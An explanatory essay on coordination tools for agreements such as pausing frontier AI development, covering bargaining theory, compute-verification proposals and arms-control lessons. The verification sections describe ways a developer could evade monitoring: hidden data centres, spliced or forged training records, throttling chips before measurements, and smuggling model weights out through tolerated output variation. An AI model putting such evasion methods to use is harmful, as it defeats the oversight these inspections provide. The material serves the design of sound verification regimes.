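# Coordination tools that do not depend on persuasion: verification, commitment, private computation and conditional cooperation

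## Why agreements fail, and what a tool without a manipulative use would be

A coordination tool is anything that helps two or more parties reach an agreement or keep one. Some are skills, such as a good mediator's ability to work out what each side wants and find terms both can accept. Others are devices and rules, such as an inspection regime, an escrow account or a sealed-bid auction. The drawback of the skills is that a person or AI system that can understand and influence others can also cheat them. Researchers in cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI could help people and machines work together, have not settled whether the devices and rules share that drawback.

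AI companies are a current example of how hard it can be to reach an agreement. In September 2026 the heads of two rivals, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, both said that AI development needs to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. In theory either company could slow down at any time, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) listed competition, profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together.

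Restraint by one company achieves little. In late November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described first steps that Anthropic was taking on its own, including a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small partly because rivals keep working and partly because Anthropic's own research continues during the delay. A company that holds back alone risks its competitive position for a benefit of that size.

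### Private information and the inability to commit

The standard account of why parties miss deals that would suit them both comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because war is costly, two rational states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two parties must divide $100. Either can instead start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if A wins with probability p and the sides bear costs c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B. The costs of fighting create this range, and the puzzle is why parties sometimes fail to settle within it.

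The argument applies to much more than armies. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from litigation to diplomacy between national AI projects.

Fearon found two main obstacles. The first is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. If each side in the example feels sure of winning, each expects fighting to be worth $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. They could solve this by sharing what they know. But a party that looks strong gets a better deal, so each has a motive to exaggerate, and a party whose advantage depends on surprise has a motive to hide it. When a state is asked what it would fight for, its best answer is whatever makes the other side demand least, whether or not it is true. The other side knows this, so it learns nothing from the answer.

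In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". In Fearon's other case, the 1904 war between Japan and Russia, Russian leaders thought victory almost certain. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and a convincing explanation of the war plan might have ruined it.

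States can make their words credible by taking steps that a bluffer would hesitate to take, such as mobilising troops. A bluffer would hesitate because mobilising creates a real risk of war, but that risk also makes it a poor way to keep the peace.

An agreement can fail because the parties cannot commit to it, even when nobody hides anything. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, and each knows the other's preferences. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because whoever trusts wrongly is dead and cannot retaliate.

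A shift in power produces the same trouble over time. Let A's chance of winning a war be p₁ today and a higher p₂ from the next period on. Once A is strong it will demand more, whatever it promises now. Fearon showed that B does better to attack at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight both sides give to the next period relative to the present one. For illustration (the numbers are not Fearon's), take δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.8, let control of everything in dispute be worth 1 per period, and let war cost B 1. Attacking now is worth 4 to B. Waiting is worth at most 1.9, even if A gives up everything in the first period. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each side, which is better than war for both, and it is out of reach because A has no way to bind its stronger future self. "Lack of trust arises here from the situation," Fearon wrote,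 and no improvement in either side's understanding of the other would remove it.

Fearon considered a third obstacle, indivisible prizes, but found it less convincing. Powell (2006) argued that it is really a commitment problem, because two claimants to one throne could toss a coin for it but have no way to hold the loser to the result. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly decides which disputes end in fighting. This limits how well the theory predicts any particular war. It does less damage to the case for coordination tools, since removing a necessary condition is enough to prevent war.

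A more serious limit, which Fearon set out at the start, is that the theory assumes each side acts as a single rational party. It leaves aside leaders who misjudge the harm a conflict would do, and leaders who gain from a conflict while other people suffer the harm. A company whose owners profit from a race while the public bears much of the risk resembles the second kind of leader, and better inspection or firmer promises between companies would not by themselves change its incentives.

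### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists represent the commitment problem with a small table. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without a binding agreement. For the two AI companies, cooperating would mean slowing down and defecting would mean racing ahead.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

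In this example of the prisoner's dilemma, players A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for B, so two rational players end up with 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

The companies' real payoffs may not have this order. Each may prefer to slow down as long as the other does too. That would make the game a stag hunt, in which joint cooperation is the best result for both players and the only danger is that they do not trust each other to cooperate. Fearon thought that small numbers of states could easily resolve a stag hunt by communicating. The endorsements of 12 September would help a lot in a stag hunt but very little in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that intended to race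 would have issued the same endorsement. Outsiders cannot tell from the endorsements which game the companies are in, so this too is private information.

### Changing the situation or changing the mind

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, insight into the other player does not help produce cooperation. Even if A could read B's thoughts, A would get a higher payoff by defecting, whatever B was planning. Skill at persuasion does help a player exploit the other, by talking them into cooperating and then defecting for a payoff of 5.

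Now suppose both players accept a rule that fines any defector 3. Defecting then yields 5 − 3 = 2 against a cooperator, less than the 3 from cooperating, and 1 − 3 = −2 against a defector, less than the 0 from cooperating. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and neither player had to persuade or understand anyone.

The fine is a structural tool, a device or rule that helps parties agree by changing what they can verify, commit to, disclose or gain. The sheriff whom the gunslingers lack would be another. A social-cognitive skill is the ability to model, predict and influence other minds, which a friend would use to talk the gunslingers out of shooting.

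Structural tools can be hard to separate from persuasion, because they also change beliefs. A satellite photograph of an empty missile silo changes what a general thinks, but the general can check the evidence, and it works equally well when an inarticulate diplomat presents it. A rough test is therefore whether a tool would still work if a dull negotiator replaced an eloquent one. Some proposals are mixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. Anthropic committed itself to the step, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. The access is structural, but judging whether a friendly manager is telling the whole story is a social-cognitive skill, and a skilled manager might still deceive the evaluator.

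Concern that many capabilities useful for cooperation are also useful for coercion goes back at least to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda written mainly at DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Understanding another party reveals its weaknesses, a system that practises recognising honest messages also learns to fake them, and a system that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. The agenda asked whether some capabilities favour cooperation disproportionately, and suggested candidates that include trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations. It led to a $15 million foundation, according to a summary of the same title by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

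The Cooperative AI Foundation now teaches this problem in a course. The unit on *Back-fire Risks* describes theory of mind (reasoning about the mental states of others), commitment and punishment as dual-use, meaning useful for both benign and harmful ends. So a structural tool can be harmful, and it may have a manipulative use, one that makes it easier to mislead people or steer them against their own interest. Whether developers should favour structural tools over social skills depends partly on how many of these tools have such a use.

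### Four kinds of misuse

Deception means causing a false belief on purpose, whether by a false statement or by a true one chosen to mislead. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with a British proposal for a peace conference, which may have led the British foreign secretary to warn Germany too late.

Economists use "persuasion" to mean changing someone's action by choosing what information they receive. The receiver reasons correctly and need not believe anything false. A company that chooses which three of its ten data centres inspectors may visit is persuading them in this sense, even if the inspectors know the company made the choice and take that into account. Persuasion often helps the receiver, but it becomes a misuse when it leads people to act against their own interest.

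Coercion means getting one's way by a credible threat to make the other party worse off, but writers differ over the baseline for "worse off". *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which draws on the philosophers Robert Nozick and Alan Wertheimer, adds the condition that the threatener has no independent right to impose the harm. By that standard, a penalty clause that both parties freely signed is not coercion. Neither is the fine of 3 in the example above, because both players accepted it, though a fine that A alone could impose on B could count as coercion. Dafoe and colleagues, by contrast, cite legal contracts as cooperation that rests on coercive power, since each party submits to punishment for breach.

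Collusion is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others outside the agreement. Bidders who rig an auction, for example, may be honest with one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation concedes that no clear technical distinction separates collusion from cooperation. The plan to slow AI development illustrates the problem, because competitors who agree to hold back their products look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Whether the agreement is prudent restraint or collusion depends on how it affects customers and the public, which cannot be determined from its mechanism.

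These misuses need separate names because a remedy for one can make another worse. A device that could prove whether speakers mean what they say would prevent deception about intentions, but it would not be safe. It would help blackmailers, because their victims could no longer hope the threat was a bluff. It would also help price-fixing rings, because their members could trust each other.

### The test: what a dishonest party gains

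We can examine a structural tool by supposing that one party is dishonest and asking who gains from the tool and whether it raises or lowers the return to lying. The return to lying is what a party gets by lying minus what it would get by being honest.

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma A promises to cooperate, and B believes the promise and cooperates. A gets 3 by keeping the promise and 5 by breaking it, so the return to lying is 2. With the fine of 3, A gets only 2 by breaking the promise, and the return to lying falls to −1.

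With the same payoffs, a tool can make lying less profitable and still help the liar. Suppose an inspector must report a defection before anyone pays the fine, and A can fool the inspector at a cost of 1. If B cooperates, A gets 5 − 1 = 4 by cheating and 3 by being honest, so A gains 1 by lying. That is less than the 2 A could gain by deceiving a trusting partner with no inspector. But a wary B would not have trusted A without an inspector, so both would have defected and received 1 each. Once B relies on the inspection and cooperates, A can cheat and get 4 while B gets 0. Because the inspection led B to trust A, A ends up better off, and B worse off, than with no inspector.

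Asking whether anyone lied does not identify the harm in a sincere threat or in a cartel whose members are honest with each other. The question of who gains must therefore include the target of the threat and the people outside the agreement.

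## Verification: checking compliance without trusting the other side

A fine for defecting is a deterrent only if someone can find out who defected. Verification means checking a claim, or compliance with an agreed limit, using evidence that does not depend on the other party's word. Inspectors have verified compliance with nuclear treaties for more than half a century, but researchers only began to work out how to do the same for AI around 2023.

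### From declaration to response

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches an agreement between the United States and China with the usual verification steps. Each side would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep records that nobody can alter without leaving traces, and a jointly run secretariat would compare these with independent evidence such as chip inventories. If the two did not match, the secretariat could challenge the country concerned and ask for access to its site. The two countries would agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and how they would respond to one.

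Inspectors can challenge a party without first accusing it of a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they first ask for clarification, then look more closely at the suspicious site or staff, then demand more intrusive access. They would require the party to switch off its chips during the investigation only in extreme cases.

Whether this deters cheating depends on the odds. Let G be the gain from cheating undetected, P the penalty for cheating, and q the probability of detection. A cheat gets G with probability 1 − q and loses P with probability q, so cheating does not pay if

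qP ≥ (1 − q)G, which is the same as q ≥ G/(G + P).

If a violator gains 10 when undetected and loses 40 when caught, inspectors need to catch 10/50, or 20%, of violations to remove the incentive to cheat. At that rate, the expected penalty (0.2 × 40 = 8) equals the expected gain (0.8 × 10 = 8).

That figure assumes that cheats lose their gain when inspectors catch them. Daley pointed out that detection comes too late to serve as a warning if a laboratory has already trained and copied the model. The cheat then keeps the 10, and the required detection rate rises to 10/40, or 25%. A state that expected cheating to win it a lasting monopoly on advanced AI might value success at 1,000, and inspectors would then have to catch 96% of violations even if cheats lost their gain when caught. Daley doubted that the leader in such a race would have any reason to accept monitoring.

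Governments have no formula for deciding how much risk to tolerate. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also use their visits to spy. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements. The treaty the powers signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

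Inspectors also flag some honest parties by mistake. Suppose they examine 2,000 declarations, of which 100 (5%) are false. They catch 90 of the false ones and wrongly flag 5% of the 1,900 honest ones, which is 95. Just over half of their 185 alarms are therefore false, because honest declarations are much more common than false ones. If they re-examine those 185 by an independent method with the same error rates, they confirm 81 of the cheats and only about 5 of the honest parties. This lowers the share of cheats caught from 90% to 81%, which is still far more than the example requires. Punishing on the first alarm would still deter cheating, but it would penalise more honest parties than cheats. False alarms also weaken deterrence a little. An honest party with a 5% risk of a penalty of 40 expects to lose 2 even without cheating, which raises the required detection rate from 20% to 24%.

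### What inspectors of AI would have to establish

Baker and colleagues base their scheme on computing power because advanced chips are specialised and bulky, whereas algorithms and data take up almost no space. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors must establish four things for these projects.

| What inspectors must establish | How a party could cheat | Main evidence |
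|---|---|---|
| The declared work really took place | Invent the record of a training run | Re-running samples of it |
| The declared work obeys the rules | Disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one | Tests of the model, data and code |
| Known data centres did no other large jobs | Run a secret project on declared chips | Workload records, power meters, network taps |
| There are no large hidden data centres | Build one in secret | Chip inventories, satellites, intelligence |

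A rational cheater will violate the agreement where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at three of these points and 15% at the fourth, the deterrence condition should use a detection probability of about 15%.

### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies hidden data centres as the most likely weak point in verification. Inspectors could fairly easily track each new chip from the factory to a registered site, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on the location, users and uses of exported chips that would take about a year to introduce and could also help monitor a future agreement.

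Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten thought investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can help detect large data centres. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip released in 2022) draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building that size. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since a site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In the one study behind these estimates, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that tried to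 hide its data centres might conceal more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

How much that matters depends on the limit. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would complete 10²⁵ operations in a month but would need about eight years for 10²⁷. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals to limit the computation used in a training run. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A site near the edge of what satellites can detect could therefore break the two stricter limits but would be almost useless for breaking the other two. As algorithms improve, however, dangerous capabilities will take less computation, so the limits will have to be lowered and smaller hidden sites will begin to matter.

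### Checking what the chips did

The simplest evidence about a known data centre is its own records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out the bookkeeping, which records each job's type, user, model and chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). They judged the basic version too easy to cheat, but estimated that further measures could keep the error to about 6% even against determined cheats. On a fleet of a million chips, a 6% error would equal the work of 60,000 chips, six times as many as at the hidden site described above.

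Inspectors can test the record of a training run by repeating parts of it. A company saves snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, during training. It would submit these with its code and data on a secured computer, where inspectors could run tests without taking the company's secrets. The inspectors would pick a random segment of the run between two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the declared training from the earlier one, and check that the result is close to the later one. If a tenth of 1,000 segments are fake, 30 random re-runs will include at least one fake with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

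Baker and colleagues describe how a careful forger could fake less by splicing together parts of different genuine runs, so that only the joint is false. If there is one false joint among 1,000 segments, inspectors who re-run 30 segments have a 3% chance of finding it. They would do better to run a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A forger might also write "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data. Inspectors could counter this by requiring the company to use the data in a random order, and by checking that each checkpoint has memorised the examples it supposedly saw last. Researchers have tried these defences only in limited experiments, and someone may find an attack that beats them all.

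Even a perfect match doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors can check this by measuring total use with electricity meters and seeing whether the declared work accounts for it. Suppose the meters show 10 million chip-hours, and the declared work would take 4 million if the chips always ran at their theoretical peak. Real chips fall far short of that peak. If the inspectors assume 40% of peak, the declared work would have taken 4/0.4 = 10 million chip-hours, matching the meters. But a company that had secretly reached 50% would have needed only 8 million, leaving 2 million for a hidden project. If the inspectors assume 50% to guard against this, an honest company that manages 40% will appear to be hiding 2 million chip-hours. Estimating more precisely how efficiently each job can run reduces this trade-off between missed violations and false alarms, but some margin of error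 will remain.

Taps on the cables between chips would give a more direct view, but each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Inspectors could therefore keep only samples, and nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Alternatively, each chip could sign a record of its own work. This would give the most direct view, but it relies on security features built into the chips under inspection, and researchers have repeatedly broken such features.

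*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping the cables between the data centre and the outside world. A device on the cables computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the company keeps the data. Later, the inspector can pick any hash and require the company to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work produced it. If the company has misreported a fraction p of its records, k random challenges expose at least one misreported record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this probability is 96%, however much traffic there is.

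This design is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, but it does not directly detect the work. A company could still leak data by hiding it in the small variations that inspectors have to tolerate when they repeat a model's answers, at roughly 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could send out 40 million bits a second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would close most of the leak. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, and they assume that data has no other way out, such as a hidden radio.

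Rules about the content of the work are also difficult to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes an automated review of training code for new methods, but warns that a user could disguise a forbidden job to get it past the reviewing program. A ban on all training would be simpler to police than a limit on it because, as Lui (2026) explained in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, inspectors would only have to confirm that chips run permitted, finished models. Lui still cautioned against relying only on this approach, since checking training itself would allow some training to continue.

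If the parties trust none of these methods, they can switch the chips off and let inspectors from the rival state confirm it, a last resort that *The Closing Window* (2026) describes. This is reliable for known sites but very expensive, because it also stops all permitted work. It may be the only choice for now. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's survey from December, concluded that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

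### Site visits, interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors could start visiting data centres now to look for hidden rooms and unmetered power cables, and to check that nobody has tampered with cameras and sensors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as ready for use, but says they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding kind of audit, which is meant to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

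Staff may know about violations that the instruments miss. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees on short visits to an office that the inspectors control, so that managers cannot tell who reported something. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If each person involved in a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20, which is just under the 20% needed in the example above. The real figure for a small group could be much lower, because a government would choose people for their loyalty and watch them. AI systems that take over engineers' work will also reduce the number of people who know about a violation.

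Interviews may reveal a violation through inconsistent answers, but they depend on how well the inspector reads people and how well the employee lies. Other parts of the regime depend less on such individual skills. Baker and colleagues observed that more reliable lie detectors would help, but declined to recommend developing them because they could be abused.

### When a passed inspection misleads

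Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under international inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) traces such failures to the design of the early safeguards. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Even careful inspections of declared sites could therefore give other countries a false picture of the whole programme.

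The failure in Iraq led governments to strengthen the system. Under newer agreements, states also declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear sites, and the IAEA can investigate a suspect location more easily, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency. Baker found no known major failure in this stronger system or in the strongest systems for verifying missile treaties and test bans. The few known attempts at serious violations, including developing a banned type of missile, were all discovered. This record is encouraging, but it covers few attempts and would not include a violation that nobody has discovered.

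A dishonest AI developer could cheat in similar ways. It could forge evidence, for instance by splicing training records. It could stage a site by slowing its chips before a scheduled measurement, which is a reason to measure at random times. Or it could exploit a narrow question by answering truthfully about its declared data centres while training a model elsewhere.

Verification makes lying less profitable as long as inspectors catch enough liars, but liars who pass inspection profit from the trust it creates. In the example with 2,000 declarations, 1,805 honest parties and 10 cheats pass, so 0.55% of those who pass are cheating. If the cheats learn to forge evidence and inspectors catch only 20 of the 100, then 80 cheats pass. They make up 4.2% of those who pass, which is hardly better than the 5% with no inspection. Anyone who hasn't heard about the forgery will still believe that only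 0.55% of those who pass are cheating.

The harm from that mistake depends on the stakes. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player who cooperates gets 3 from an honest partner and 0 from a cheat, and mutual defection gives 1. Cooperating with partners who have passed inspection is clearly worthwhile even if 4.2% of them are cheats. If trusting a cheat instead loses 100, cooperating is worth about 2.4 when 0.55% are cheats but −1.4 when 4.2% are, and in the second case the victim would have been better off with no inspection.

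Baker and colleagues propose collecting several kinds of evidence that a cheat would have to falsify separately. Their six layers are chip security features, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Forging the technical evidence requires accomplices, each of whom might talk. Three independent checks that each catch half of violations together catch 87.5%, but if one forged log can defeat all three, the second and third add nothing. Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of honest parties, three independent checks together wrongly flag about 14%.

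Extra layers of verification cannot fix a rule that measures the wrong thing. Daley noted that a more efficient algorithm could let a developer stay under a limit on computation and still produce the kind of model the limit was supposed to prevent. The developer would then pass verification with genuine evidence.

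## When more transparency prevents agreement

Inspectors catch more cheating when they can see more, but parties often refuse inspection, sometimes for honest reasons. Transparency is how much of a party's actions, information or bargaining others can observe. If two AI companies negotiated a slowdown, outsiders might watch the talks (the process), read the agreement (its terms), check whether the companies kept it (compliance), or learn how strong each company was (capabilities). Openness about one of these can help the companies agree while openness about another prevents agreement.

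### Negotiators who perform for their own side

Most negotiators act for someone else, such as voters or shareholders, who cannot be sure that the negotiator is loyal or competent. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, modelled talks between representatives of two governments. The representatives have private information about the smallest offer that each public would accept. Each public suspects that its representative may not share its views, and the representatives care about their reputation with the public as well as about the policy. If reputation matters enough to them, openness makes them pay more attention to what the public wants. It also gives them a reason to posture by taking uncompromising positions, which makes the talks more likely to fail.

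Suppose a negotiator can accept an offer worth 3 to the public, or hold out for 5 with an even chance of getting nothing. Holding out is worth 2.5 on average, so in private the negotiator accepts. Now suppose the public is watching, and the negotiator would lose 1 in reputation by accepting without a fight. Accepting is then worth only 2 to the negotiator, who holds out. Half of such talks fail, and the public gets 2.5 on average instead of 3.

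Transparency can also prevent agreement when employers doubt their negotiators' skill rather than their loyalty. In a model by Fingleton and Raith (2005), a buyer and a seller each send an agent to bargain over a price. Only skilled agents can find out the other side's limit, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will take. All agents want their employers to think they are skilled. Because skilled agents know when it is safe to demand more, a tough bid looks like a sign of skill, and unskilled agents sometimes make tough bids blindly. They do this more often when employers can watch the whole negotiation and not just see its result. The working paper, *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, concluded that bargaining behind closed doors is more efficient because it leads to fewer delays and failures.

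The employers may encourage this themselves. PsyPost reported an experiment by scientists from the Max Planck Society and Harvard University in which people tended to choose representatives who used extortion. These representatives contributed as little as possible to a shared target, so that others had to make up the difference.

### Does posturing sink real deals?

Negotiators seem to bargain harder when they are observed. *Striking a pose* (Cross, 2013) found that negotiators in the Council of the European Union, where national governments bargain over EU laws, took more extreme opening positions when outsiders could observe them. But a tough opening does not have to prevent agreement. *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* (1994) models a negotiator whose constituents can watch the talks and end them after a rejected offer. The negotiator demands more, but the other side becomes less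 likely to refuse because it fears the constituents will end the talks, so openness changes who gets the better deal.

The most direct evidence that transparency can prevent agreement comes from *Accountability and Coalitions* (Bouwman, van Thiel and colleagues, 2017), a classroom experiment in which Dutch students bargained in groups of three over how to share points. All three together could share 80, while the possible pairs could share 70, 60 or 40. However they divided the 80, some pair could get more by excluding the third student, because satisfying every pair at once would take at least (70 + 60 + 40)/2 = 85 points. In some sessions, a randomly chosen viewer watched each student and held them to account. The watched groups earned fewer points, formed fewer three-way coalitions and were more likely to reach no deal. The experiment took place on a single day with students from one course,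 and the highest scorer won a box of chocolates, so it provides little evidence about how often ministers fail to agree.

Hagemann and Franchino (2016) argued in *Transparency vs efficiency?* that publishing the Council's records may prevent failures. In their model, one government demands an amendment to a draft law. A strong government will block the law if it doesn't get the amendment. A weak one only pretends that it will, and the other governments cannot tell which kind they face. For illustration, suppose the others get 10 if the original law passes, 6 if they accept the amendment and 0 if the law fails. A weak government gets 10 from the amended law and 4 from the original. It loses 1 by drafting the amendment, and c in reputation by publicly posing as strong.

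If 70% of governments are weak and c is 2, a weak government can gain by bluffing. The other governments then reject half of all demands. The law fails when they reject a strong government's demand, and since 30% of governments are strong, this happens 15% of the time. If official records raise c to 6, a successful bluff gives a weak government 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, less than the 4 it gets by keeping quiet. Only strong governments then demand amendments, the others accept them, and no law fails.

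In Stasavage's model too, publicity gives negotiators more to lose by backing down. This prevents failed negotiations when it deters bluffs, but causes them when it deters concessions needed for a deal.

The Council's history offers some support for Hagemann and Franchino. The average time to pass a law fell from 24 months in 1999–2004 to 17 months in 2009–2014, although the Council published more of its records and grew from 15 members to more than 25. None of the 23 ministers and officials they interviewed thought that public records generally made agreement harder, but several thought records could do so on important matters that require unanimity. The Council decides more than 85% of laws by qualified majority, but a treaty between rival states or a pact between AI companies would be an important matter that requires unanimity.

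These figures cannot isolate the effect of transparency. The number of laws fell after the Lisbon Treaty of 2009, which was one of the transparency reforms. Hagemann and Franchino attributed the fall mainly to the treaty's other changes and the euro crisis, and acknowledged that a push to settle laws at an early stage may explain the shorter times. *Transparency and the efficiency of multi-actor decision-making processes* (2020) examined 244 EU legislative processes between 2014 and 2019 and found that transparency did not affect their length, which depended on political complexity.

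Publishing records is also much less open than negotiating in public. The Council can withhold documents, and LSE's *The trade-off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision making* (2019) found that it usually does so on the grounds that release would stop representatives changing position during the talks. A witness told the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2018) that records tend to come out after negotiations end. The Council's experience is therefore good evidence that parties can publish a record afterwards without much harm, but poor evidence of what would happen if the public watched every offer.

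### Inspections that reveal weaknesses

Rivals have a different reason to avoid each other's monitoring. An inspector who comes to count missiles also learns where they are. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

Suppose A wants to be sure that B is not arming. A deal would save B the 10 it would spend on arming. On a scale from 0 to 1, A must monitor B at a level of at least 0.6 to deter cheating. Monitoring also exposes B's weaknesses, and B's loss from this exposure is 20 times the monitoring level. At 0.6 B would lose 12, more than the 10 it would save, so it refuses. B would accept monitoring only up to 0.5, so no deal is possible. If a tool halved the exposure without reducing what A learns about arming, B's loss would fall to 6 and B would gain 4 from the deal.

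In Coe and Vaynman's model, B can secretly invest in arms in each period at a cost k, with probability λ of success. If the attempt does not succeed, A detects it with probability τ. A deal can keep B honest if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k,

where δ is again the weight given to the next period, S is the total value the deal creates for both sides, and G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B expects to gain. For δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 2 and G = 5, the right side is 0.8, and τ must be at least 0.31. The more quickly B can arm, or the more B would gain from it, the closer the monitoring has to be.

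Monitoring has an upper limit because A, the inspector, may be tempted to exploit what it learns. If inspections show A how to win, A may prefer to attack or outbuild B rather than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman showed that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Deals can fail because monitoring also gives A better means of coercing B, and A cannot commit not to use them.

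Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at the presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. Inspectors had to examine the Office because it was responsible for hiding weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam's life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman concluded that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between verification and the regime's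 security. That is a lot to infer from one obstacle, but the recordings make it hard to believe that Iraq obstructed inspectors only because it had something banned to hide.

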